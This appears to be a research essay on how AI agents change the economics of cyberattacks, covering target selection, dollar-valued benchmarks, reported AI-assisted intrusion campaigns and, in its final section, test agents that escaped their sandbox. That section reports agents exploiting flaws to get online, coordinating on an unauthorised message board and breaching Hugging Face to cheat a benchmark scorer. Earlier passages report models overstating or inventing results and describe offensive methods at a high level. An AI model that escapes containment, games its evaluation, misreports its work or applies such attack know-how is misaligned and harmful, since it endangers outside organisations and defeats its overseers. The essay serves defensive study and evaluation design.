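Herley uses this reasoning to explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories about West African fortunes. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with this fraud. Sending the emails takes almost no effort, but the scammer then has to correspond at length with the people who reply, most of whom would realise what was happening before they paid. An absurd story puts off many of these people at the start. A more believable one would probably attract a few more victims, but also many more people who waste the scammer's time.

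Herley's explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since he had no data on scammers' costs or profits. If it is right, researchers should perhaps test whether models can write deliberately suspicious messages that identify the most susceptible people, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest.

Language models may also remove the reason for screening. If a model can handle the correspondence for a few cents, the scammer loses very little on people who reply but never pay, and a believable email becomes the better choice. If emails in this kind of fraud became more believable, that would be some evidence that scammers had automated the correspondence.

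### Small and neglected targets

Software with few users has had some protection because attacking it wasn't worth the effort. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will weaken that protection. They measure the value of an attack as

$$\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims} - \text{cost of finding and exploiting the flaw}.$$

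Suppose an attacker earns $1 from each user of a vulnerable program. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs $500,000 to develop, and one for a program with 10,000 users costs $20,000. The attacker makes $9.5 million from the popular program and loses $10,000 on the less popular one. If a model reduces the cost of the second exploit to $1,000, the attacker makes $9,000 from it and can move on to thousands of similar programs.

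In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI had made it profitable to attack software with few users. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 randomly selected browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these reports by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, not counting the researchers' time. The researchers concluded that such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable yet, but would become so if the same ability became much cheaper. Models have improved a great deal since then. Only one developer replied to the researchers' warnings, which suggests that flaws in neglected software may also go unfixed for longer.

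Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to an attacker. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the flaw doesn't exist, the attack loses only 10% of its value. This is true when failures cost almost nothing, but their formula omits the cost of attacking someone who yields nothing, which drives Herley's results. In their own experiment, 35 of the 54 reports were wrong, and people had to separate them from the correct ones. Carlini and colleagues expect this cost to approach zero once models can check their own findings.

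The paper also covers what attackers could do after breaking in. Criminals have usually treated all victims alike, for example by encrypting everyone's files, because studying each victim took too much work. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a public archive of emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron and asked the model to describe the people each employee wrote to. It identified one employee who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. This comes close to a test of target selection, since the model went through a pool of possible victims and found a promising one. However, the experiment doesn't show how many others the model missed. Processing the whole archive would also have cost several thousand dollars.

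### Scoring agents in money

Researchers usually have to guess what a vulnerability is worth to an attacker, but they can measure it more directly for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested models on simulated copies of blockchains and counted how much money the models could have stolen.

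In one part of the study, agents exploited 19 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Two of those contracts accounted for 92% of the money. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of an exploit and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A less skilled attacker could therefore earn more than a more skilled one by choosing contracts that hold more money.

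Their results also show that solve rates can miss differences in how models choose targets. On one task, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same vulnerability. Opus took more because it looked for other places where the flaw applied and attacked those too. A normal benchmark would have recorded one success for each model.

The researchers also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218 before wages.

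Herley's condition explains why the profit was so small. With average revenue of $1,847 per success and a cost of $1.22 per attempt, the attack is profitable if more than 0.066% of the contracts are exploitable. The attack succeeded on 2 of 2,849 contracts, or 0.070%. With only two successes, the true share of exploitable contracts of this kind could easily be too low for the attack to be profitable.

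The researchers did most of the selection before the agents started. They began with about 9.4 million contracts and kept those that followed a common standard for digital tokens, had been traded recently, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 on all 9.4 million at the same price per contract would have cost about $11.5 million, so these simple, human-written filters saved far more money than the agents made.

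The agents did not decide which of the remaining contracts to try first or which to skip. If GPT-5 had ranked them and put both vulnerable contracts in the first tenth of its list, an attacker who stopped there would have spent about $350 and made about $3,350, roughly 15 times the actual profit. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers could use clues such as patterns in the code to avoid hopeless contracts, but they did not test whether a model could do this.

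Timing also mattered. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025 but would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June. A real attacker exploited the other four days after the agents found it. The study used a snapshot of each contract from a single day, so it didn't test whether an agent would wait for a contract to hold more money or attack before a competitor did.

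BountyBench, which uses flaws that companies had paid bounties for, also gives results in dollars. In its detection task, an agent receives a system and has to find any of its listed flaws. According to Stanford CRFM, three of the 2025 agents each succeeded two times out of 40 (5%), but the rewards for the flaws they found ranged from $1,025 to $2,400. The best agent found five flaws worth $3,720.

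The dollar amounts in BountyBench are what companies paid honest researchers. A criminal might earn much more from the same flaw, or nothing if the system holds no valuable data. BountyBench also assigns the agent a system for each task. Testers could turn it into a small test of target selection by offering the agent all 25 systems and a budget large enough for only five.

### Automated research on people

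People are targets too, and learning enough about someone to deceive them used to take a lot of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail the phishing experiment in which an automated system got 54% of recipients to click. The system's research agent used GPT-4o to search the web for each person and write a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8%, the agent found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described the wrong person.

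When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they needed about 34 minutes per person, including 10 minutes to write the email. The automated system did it for about four cents per person. At those rates, preparing emails for 1,000 people would take more than 550 hours by hand but cost about $40 with the model. An attacker could afford to research everyone before deciding whom to attack.

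The experiment doesn't test that decision, because the 101 participants had signed up through flyers and university emails, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random. Participants had also stated their affiliation and field, which made it easy to find the right person. The experiment counted clicks, but in Herley's terms an attack fails if the target clicks and then gives nothing away.

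Heiding and colleagues also model the economics of phishing, and estimate that AI could make it up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. They assume that attackers know nothing about a person's income or gullibility before choosing whom to target. This simplifies the calculation but excludes any benefit from using the profiles to select victims, so the estimate could be too low for attackers who use them that way.

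### A pool of 1,000 organisations

A direct test of selection would give the agent many possible targets and too small a budget to try them all. Suppose testers create 1,000 simulated organisations, each with a website, job advertisements, some visible software and a short history. Twenty are vulnerable, and attacks on those twenty always succeed. Each attempt costs $100, and the agent can afford 100 attempts.

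If 20 of 1,000 organisations are vulnerable, an agent that chooses 100 at random will find two of them on average. An agent that ranks all 1,000 and places 10 of the vulnerable ones in its first 100 does five times as well.

**Lift over random choice** compares the success rate among the chosen targets with the rate in the whole pool. If an agent makes $k$ attempts and $s$ succeed, in a pool of $N$ organisations of which $V$ are vulnerable, then

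$$\text{lift} = \frac{s/k}{V/N} = \frac{10/100}{20/1000} = 5.$$

**Cost per success** is the total cost divided by the number of successes. It falls from $5,000 with random choice to $1,000 with the ranking.

**Shortfall against perfect knowledge** is the share of possible successes that the agent missed. The possible successes are those that someone with the same budget would achieve if they knew which organisations were vulnerable. That person would find all 20, so the shortfall here is 50%.

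| How the agent chooses 100 targets | Successes | Lift | Cost per success | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 2 | 1 | $5,000 | 90% |
| With the ranking | 10 | 5 | $1,000 | 50% |
| With perfect knowledge | 20 | 10 | $500 | 0% |

An attacker with perfect knowledge would stop after 20 attempts and pay $100 per success, but the table keeps the number of attempts the same so that only the choice of targets differs.

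The cost should include the research. If the agent spends $5 studying each of the 1,000 organisations, the total rises from $10,000 to $15,000 and the cost per success from $1,000 to $1,500. Ranking targets is still much cheaper than choosing them at random, but the advantage would disappear if research cost $40 per organisation.

Counting successes is also misleading when targets differ in value, as the smart contracts did. Suppose one of the 20 vulnerable organisations is worth $500,000 to an attacker and the other 19 are worth $5,000 each. An agent that finds ten of the $5,000 organisations has a lift of 5 but misses 92% of the available money. An agent that finds only two organisations, including the $500,000 one, has a lift of 1 and misses 15%. Testers should therefore calculate the shortfall in money as well as in successes.

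A test with one pool of this size can detect only a large lift. Random choice would almost never find ten vulnerable organisations in 100 attempts, but it would find four or more about 13% of the time. Testers would have to repeat the test with several pools to tell whether a model with a lift of 2 is better than chance.

The hardest part of designing the test is deciding what the agent can see. The public information must give some clue to which organisations are vulnerable, or no ranking can beat chance. But if every vulnerable organisation advertises an outdated server, the agent can identify them just by reading that information. Testers could base the strength of the clues on records of past intrusions, and add decoys that look weak but are well protected. Herley suggests that defenders use decoys too, because a few convincing ones can make an attack unprofitable when viable victims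 are rare.

Vulnerability also depends on the attacker. An older model may be unable to break into a network that GPT-6 Astra can, so the two models have different good targets. Testers could first score each model's ranking of targets against a fixed list, which separates selection from hacking skill. They could then let the agent attack with one budget for the whole pool and record how much it uses on organisations it never gets into, which would show whether it gives up on them soon enough.

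### If attacks become cheap enough to try everyone

One objection is that automation will make target selection unnecessary. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so even a low success rate makes money. In Herley's model, too, an attacker has no reason to leave anyone out in the extreme case where an attempt costs nothing, as with spam.

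If attempts are cheap enough, the attacker should try all 1,000 organisations in the pool, and the ranking affects only the order. Suppose each success is worth $5,000. After the first 100 attempts with the ranking, ten vulnerable organisations remain among the other 900. At $100 per attempt, attacking all 900 would cost $9,000 per success, so the attacker should stop. At $1 per attempt, it would cost $90 per success, so the attacker should continue. The break-even cost is about $55 per attempt.

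Current prices fall on both sides of that line. An attempt on a smart contract cost $1.22 in 2025, whereas a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. Attempts on weaker networks should be cheaper, and prices will probably keep falling. But Herley points out that stealing money often also takes work for each victim, such as recruiting people to move it out of bank accounts. Using a zero-day against thousands of organisations also makes it more likely that someone will notice and patch it. The objection is therefore strongest for simple attacks on poorly watched targets, where models can also collect the money.

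The argument that attackers can make up for failures by moving to easier targets doesn't apply to most espionage and sabotage. A spy who wants one ministry's correspondence can't get it by breaking into 50 dental practices, and the ministry probably has staff watching for intruders. Carlini et al. and Zhuo et al. both limit their arguments to attackers who want money.

For these attackers, a test that names the organisation is realistic, but their choice of how to get in still matters. A spy may be able to get in through any of several hundred employees, a supplier or a forgotten server, and a clumsy attempt on one can alert the people guarding the others. A test of this choice would name the organisation, offer many ways in, and make the remaining ones harder after each attempt that the defenders notice.

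## What reported intrusions show

In most of the AI-assisted intrusions that investigators have described, a person named the victims, as testers do, and an AI model did much of the work that followed. Reports of these intrusions are the only evidence of what attackers do with AI outside designed tests. They show which models attackers use, how they divide the work and what they steal.

Nobody can calculate a solve rate from the reports, because investigators mostly learn about attacks that somebody noticed. An agent that copied a database without setting off an alarm may never appear in a report, so the published cases probably make AI attackers look easier to detect than they are.

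Some of the best evidence also comes from careless attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean banks partly through folders the attacker had left open to the public. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that another company, Check Point, read the databases of ten misconfigured control panels out of the 1,608 it found running. Attackers who know how to hide their servers may get better results from the same software.

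It is often unclear who carried out an attack. CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China probably carried out the bank attacks, but it has not confirmed a link to the state. The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests. Microsoft stressed that one campaign against its cloud customers did not result from a vulnerability in its products, and CrowdStrike's advice on another campaign includes installing a monitoring tool of the kind it sells. Their findings may well be right, but outsiders can rarely check them.

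### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They breached a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

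Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. It did reconnaissance, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through networks and copied data out. The human operators stepped in at four to six critical points per target, according to HSToday (2025). For 30 targets, that comes to 120 to 180 human decisions.

The attackers concealed their purpose by posing as a security firm and giving Claude small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. In earlier tests by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, chat assistants similarly complied with at least 90% of small, neutrally phrased tasks.

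The 80% to 90% figure describes the share of operations that Claude performed, which can be much larger than the share of labour it saved. A model that sends several requests per second can perform thousands of operations while a person thinks about one decision. A labour saving of 80% to 90% would have let the same staff attack five to ten times as many targets, but the real saving was much smaller if the few human decisions took most of the skilled time.

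The attackers also had to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agents in the Canadian studies of simulated networks also misread partial results as success.

### ARTEX and its victims

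GTG-1002 had to build its own software around Claude. HSToday wrote in 2025 that such tools would probably be on sale within two years, but a free one, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026. ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework, meaning software that connects language models to hacking tools and lets them carry out stages of an attack. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how the operator connects a model, since ARTEX has none of its own, and types in an objective, which ARTEX divides into tasks for several agents.

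The developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, says ARTEX was only for authorised security testing, and withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of attacks. Copies and a commercial version still circulate.

Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured servers. That leaves about 815 that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). The count includes some consoles that belong to legitimate testers and misses those that are invisible from outside. The FBI reported more than 1,600. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) traces that figure to Censys through another news outlet, although it fits Check Point's count of 1,608 better. Either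 way, the FBI was repeating a private company's number without independently confirming it.

Four sets of attacks account for most of the detailed evidence:

- In the South Korean bank attacks, the intruder stole personal data on about 67,000 people. One way in was a loan enquiry service for brokers, and another was a mobile system for employees.
- A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and considers aligned with the Chinese state, abused a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. The service had standing permission to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 environments, or "tenants", and the attackers obtained the secret it used to log in.
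- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. They included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies.
- The ten exposed control panels gave Check Point a view of several criminal campaigns from the attackers' side, including attempts to steal cryptocurrency, game accounts and the certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps.

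iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in only part of October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Part of that increase may come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX.

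### How many attempts succeeded

News reports about the FBI's alert of 13 November disagree on whether the group in the ConnectWise case gained access to more than 2,250 tenants or only attempted to sign in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says that the compromise enabled access, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes the same number as attempted sign-ins. The figure refers to attempts, because Microsoft, which published it in October, wrote that the group had used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

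Huntress, a security firm, first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 of the 2,250 tenants, or 7%. A day later it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and the attackers had succeeded at more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. That is about 30% of the tenants with such activity, or at least 13% of all 2,250. The true share could be higher, because ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants and Huntress warned that there could be more victims.

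These rates are weak evidence of the agents' hacking skill because the attackers were using credentials stolen from a single supplier. The 300 sign-ins are closer to one success than to 300 independent ones. ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers got the credentials. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that they used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the group began using the agents after it already had access. If the second account is right, people may have done the hardest part, which was gaining that access.

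The same group also tried to guess passwords, without success. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins on 327 accounts. These failures are limited evidence that the method doesn't work, because the accounts belonged to only eight organisations. If the attackers had a 31% chance of getting into each organisation, they would still fail at all eight about 5% of the time ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$).

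CrowdStrike has given two figures for Vapor Panda's successful intrusions. In its report, it confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, about 4% of those it attacked. It also told the news site CyberScoop, with moderate confidence, that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. The figures are compatible because they use different standards of proof, but an analyst who puts one of them into a risk model could still be wrong by a factor of 15.

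| Campaign | What the attackers tried | What succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | about 30 organisations | "a small number" of breaches | unknown |
| Storm-0940, guessing passwords | 8 organisations | no logins | 0% |
| Storm-0940, stolen credentials, first count | over 2,250 tenants | 162 confirmed sign-ins | about 7%, a minimum |
| Storm-0940, stolen credentials, next day | over 2,250 tenants | over 300 sign-ins | about 13%, a minimum |
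| Vapor Panda, confirmed activity | over 200 organisations | 9 | about 4% |
| Vapor Panda, with less certain cases | over 200 organisations | about 140 | about 70% |

A break-in may also yield nothing useful. In one campaign that Check Point studied, agents attacked ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps and collected more than 300 certificates with their passwords. Only three suited the attacker's purpose, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Using the models cost $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

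In another campaign, an attacker collected more than 190,000 logins for a mobile game. About 3.3% of a tested sample still worked, so Check Point estimated that the attacker had around 6,000 working logins. An evaluation that counted stolen records would have overstated the number of working logins by a factor of about 30.

### Familiar methods and neglected systems

Most of these attackers did not need zero-days. Many ARTEX attacks relied on weak or known passwords and on accounts without two-factor authentication, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body using authentication keys from a file dated 2022, and the victim had probably not changed the keys since then. A model's ability to break into a fully patched browser was irrelevant to these attacks.

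The US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion in an alert of 30 November. It had responded to many incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, pursue more organisations and try a greater variety of routes, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, so its alert is better evidence about attackers' methods than about how often these attacks happen.

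Which systems are attacked within an organisation may be changing, though. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, older services and the servers behind mobile apps. The two Korean bank systems fit that description. In the game campaign, agents found that some servers kept sensitive data in ordinary files that anyone on the internet could open.

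Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks AI agents have ended the shortage of skilled labour that made attackers reserve close attention for valuable victims. He argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents make it practical to examine an obscure company's home-made applications and forgotten web addresses. Carlini and colleagues made a similar prediction about software with few users, although their own trial in 2025 was not yet profitable. The ARTEX cases show that attackers now attempt such attacks, but nobody can tell whether they are profitable without knowing what the three certificates were worth.

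These findings make it less clear that the attackers did without new flaws. A mistake in one company's own application has no public record or ready-made patch, so an agent that finds it has discovered a new flaw, even if the type of mistake is old. AISI's search of its own cloud platform tested the ability to find such flaws much more directly than a benchmark of published vulnerabilities does.

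Attackers may also be starting to use AI for zero-days in the usual sense. Google has reported a 2026 case in which attackers apparently used AI to build a zero-day exploit. One case can't show how common this is, and it can be hard to tell from a finished exploit whether a model wrote it.

### Who chose the targets

People chose the victims in the GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda campaigns. They also did so in attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky investigated, where the attackers used a different framework, CyberStrikeAI. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in the Vapor Panda and CyberStrikeAI cases, a person picked the targets and set the goals, and the model decided which commands to run.

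In one campaign that Check Point studied, the operator began with 292 targets connected with cryptocurrency payments. When the first attempts brought in no money, the operator let the agents look for more victims themselves. Over four days the agents exchanged about 400,000 messages and reported 230 security findings, some of which gave them access to databases, but they stole nothing of value. Agents sometimes took a routine server reply as proof that they had transferred money.

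This is the closest thing to a real test of target selection, and the agents failed it. They found organisations that were vulnerable but not viable in Herley's sense. Poor selection may not entirely explain the failure, because the agents could have chosen well and still ended with a zero result if they lacked the skill to move the money.

People also choose targets poorly. In the ConnectWise attacks, Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 organisations that work on policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that all 16 attempts failed because most of the organisations didn't use ConnectWise. Whoever or whatever drew up the list had chosen valuable targets without checking that the stolen credential would work on them. The mistake wasted little effort, because a sign-in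 attempt takes almost none. An attacker who had to spend a week on each target would have had more reason to check first.

Attackers can also run their agents on stolen access to AI models. In October and early November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for keys to commercial AI models. According to Amazon, the attackers used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. An attacker who doesn't pay for tokens can still find this worthwhile when very few attempts succeed. Amazon could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved on other people's systems, and it had only moderate confidence that the software was ARTEX.

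### How much the agents did alone

The cases provide their most impressive evidence for coordination. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a main agent gave work to planners and workers that recorded their findings in a shared graph. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the agents pursued several routes at once and switched when one failed. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against hacking groups, said a person typing commands might reach 40 an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500.

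The number of commands is a poor measure of progress. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign sent each other about 1,700 messages for every reported finding, and none of the findings led to any money. Transcripts from the more successful Vapor Panda campaign show the operator stepping in at decision points.

The operator's help could be decisive. In the Greek case, a person gave the agent the 2022 file and a remote-access key from an email leak in 2024. The agent used the file to read mailboxes, and it combined the key with settings it had found in someone's email to reach the internal network. The agent coordinated several steps, but it might have had no way in without the file and the key, and it found neither itself. Unlike testers, investigators can't rerun the attack with the operator's help removed to see whether the agent would still get in.

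Commenting on the Vapor Panda campaign, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said he had seen no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Check Point, by contrast, found campaigns in which operators mostly asked for progress updates. Nambiar attributed the Vapor Panda campaign to unsophisticated attackers, but CrowdStrike considers the group sophisticated.

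Part of the disagreement is about which attacks count as autonomous. In every reported campaign, a person set up the software and chose a goal, unlike in the breaches where agents under test attacked outsiders without being told to. The amount of human help after that varied widely. The cryptocurrency campaign had the least help and earned nothing, while the espionage campaign with an active operator reached government mailboxes. The two campaigns had different goals and attackers, so they can't establish that the operator made the difference, but they are a reason for tests to compare agents with and without human help.

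### Access until 2028

Some attackers tried to keep their access. Vapor Panda installed a backdoor, software that lets an intruder return, at the nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed its activity. In one tenant that Huntress examined after the ConnectWise breach, the intruder had added credentials to two other applications and set them to last until 2028. These credentials would have let the intruder back in after ConnectWise cancelled its own. Microsoft found that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations.

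The CyberStrikeAI attacks are the best evidence of an agent establishing persistence by itself. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they connected the agent to the network, it set up lasting access and examined the machine within two minutes. It took three to four days to gain control of the accounts that administer the whole network.

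A case report of a successful intrusion doesn't show that CyberPersistBench underestimated such agents, even though its best model established lasting access in only 42% of tasks. Agents that failed may have left nothing to investigate. A credential valid until 2028 also doesn't prove that an intruder could have stayed until then. Huntress found and removed the one it knew about. The published accounts don't follow any agent through weeks of attempts to remove it, so they add little to what tests have shown about that part of persistence.

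### Speed in place of stealth

Investigators agree that these attacks are conspicuous. The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts. Storm-0940's password guessing peaked at 2,900 failures a minute, and almost 98% of that activity took place while the attackers were locked out. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre says agents currently favour speed over stealth, so it expects them to run into decoys. Amazon's decoys caught some.

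This carelessness fits the experiments in which attacking agents made tens of thousands of login attempts, and Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion. The one sign of more care is in the Vapor Panda transcripts, where a human operator told the agents to find machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. That instruction is consistent with some of the carelessness being default behaviour that an attacker can change.

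An attacker who is easy to detect can still succeed if nobody responds in time. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and in the CyberStrikeAI case the agent moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than one hour. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but a company may need an hour to decide to take an important system offline. A company that took that long would not have stopped the database theft, even with perfect detection.

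Experiments with AI defenders may be too optimistic about how quickly organisations can contain an intrusion. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one defending agent contained an intruder 16 minutes after noticing it, but it had no manager to consult or customers to inconvenience. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, held a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, some of whose organisations had already been breached. It concluded that the hardest problems were organisational, such as approvals that need a person's signature and teams that can handle only one incident at a time.

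Meyers nevertheless says companies can detect and stop these attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. His company sells that kind of monitoring, but the failed password guessing supports him to some extent. Automatic lockouts don't require a human decision.

### Cheap models and very large budgets

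The attackers mostly used models well behind the frontier. The FBI found that the DeepSeek Flash family dominated, and attributed this to a balance of ability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. Only three of the ten control panels that Check Point read had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards stop only one model from helping, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then continued the attack with more permissive Chinese models.

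This was partly predictable from benchmarks, since DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less in the cost-limited version of Cybench.

These attackers used far more tokens than standard tests allow. AISI allows up to 100 million in its ranges. The certificate campaign processed about 36 billion across ten services, or 3.6 billion per service, which is 36 times AISI's limit. In a single Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion, so the whole intrusion used at least 14 times the limit. A cheap model that fails within AISI's limit might succeed with the number of tokens attackers already give it, if it uses the extra tokens to try different approaches rather than repeat the same mistake.

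Attackers can afford such budgets because the tokens are cheap. The 36 billion tokens cost $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens, at least 55 times as much. The comparison is rough because model providers often charge less for text that a model has already read, and the two totals may include different amounts of such text.

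### Weak targets and well-defended ones

The most impressive test results may overstate the present danger to a well-defended organisation. The models that beat Zero Energy did so with OpenAI's safeguards switched off and no security team on the network. The reported attackers mostly had weaker models, and Microsoft says most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. None of these reports shows an agent getting into a hardened network on its own and staying there despite a capable team's efforts to remove it.

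The tests may understate the risk to poorly defended organisations. A model that fails against hardened targets may still be able to break into a company that has an old password on a forgotten server. The cases in 2026 involved models that any attacker could already get, so restricting access to the next frontier model would not have prevented them.

Attackers can also do more harm while succeeding less often. In an invented example, a skilled team working by hand attacks ten organisations and gets into four. With agents, it attacks 200 and gets into ten. Its success rate falls from 40% to 5%, but it has two and a half times as many victims. A benchmark that reports only the success rate would rank using agents far below working by hand.

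Important targets can be poorly defended. Vapor Panda's victims included government bodies, but the Greek one had apparently left its keys unchanged for four years, so that breach doesn't show that cheap models can defeat strong security. Most reports give the victim's industry but little detail about how well it had protected itself. To learn how far results from ranges such as Zero Energy carry over to real networks, researchers would need investigators to record which protections each targeted organisation had switched on, including organisations where the attack failed.

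## When agents under test acted on real systems

Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked real organisations and people whom nobody had named as targets. The testers had records of what the agents did, often including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They also knew roughly how many runs or agents they had started, which investigators of criminal intrusions rarely know.

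But because these were accidents, nobody had chosen the victims to represent a wider group or set up a comparison. All three testers had also switched off safeguards that normally block hacking.

| Tester | What it ran | How many attacked outsiders | Time before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | tens of thousands of agents | about 700 agents | 8 days from the start of the main attack |
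| AISI | 122 runs | 10 runs | about 3 days |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs reviewed | 6 runs | about 3 months for the earliest |

The rates were 8.2% of AISI's runs and 0.004% of Anthropic's. Much of the difference probably arises because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which its Claude models could have obtained it.

### The Hugging Face breach

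In early July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in its research environment to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers in the production system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster of machines. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

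Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

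The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Many of them had impossible tasks, because some of ExploitGym's flaws can't be exploited in the way the task demands. They soon found a way to produce the flag without an exploit, but they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a transcript check.

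OpenAI's account gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that search mattered less, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

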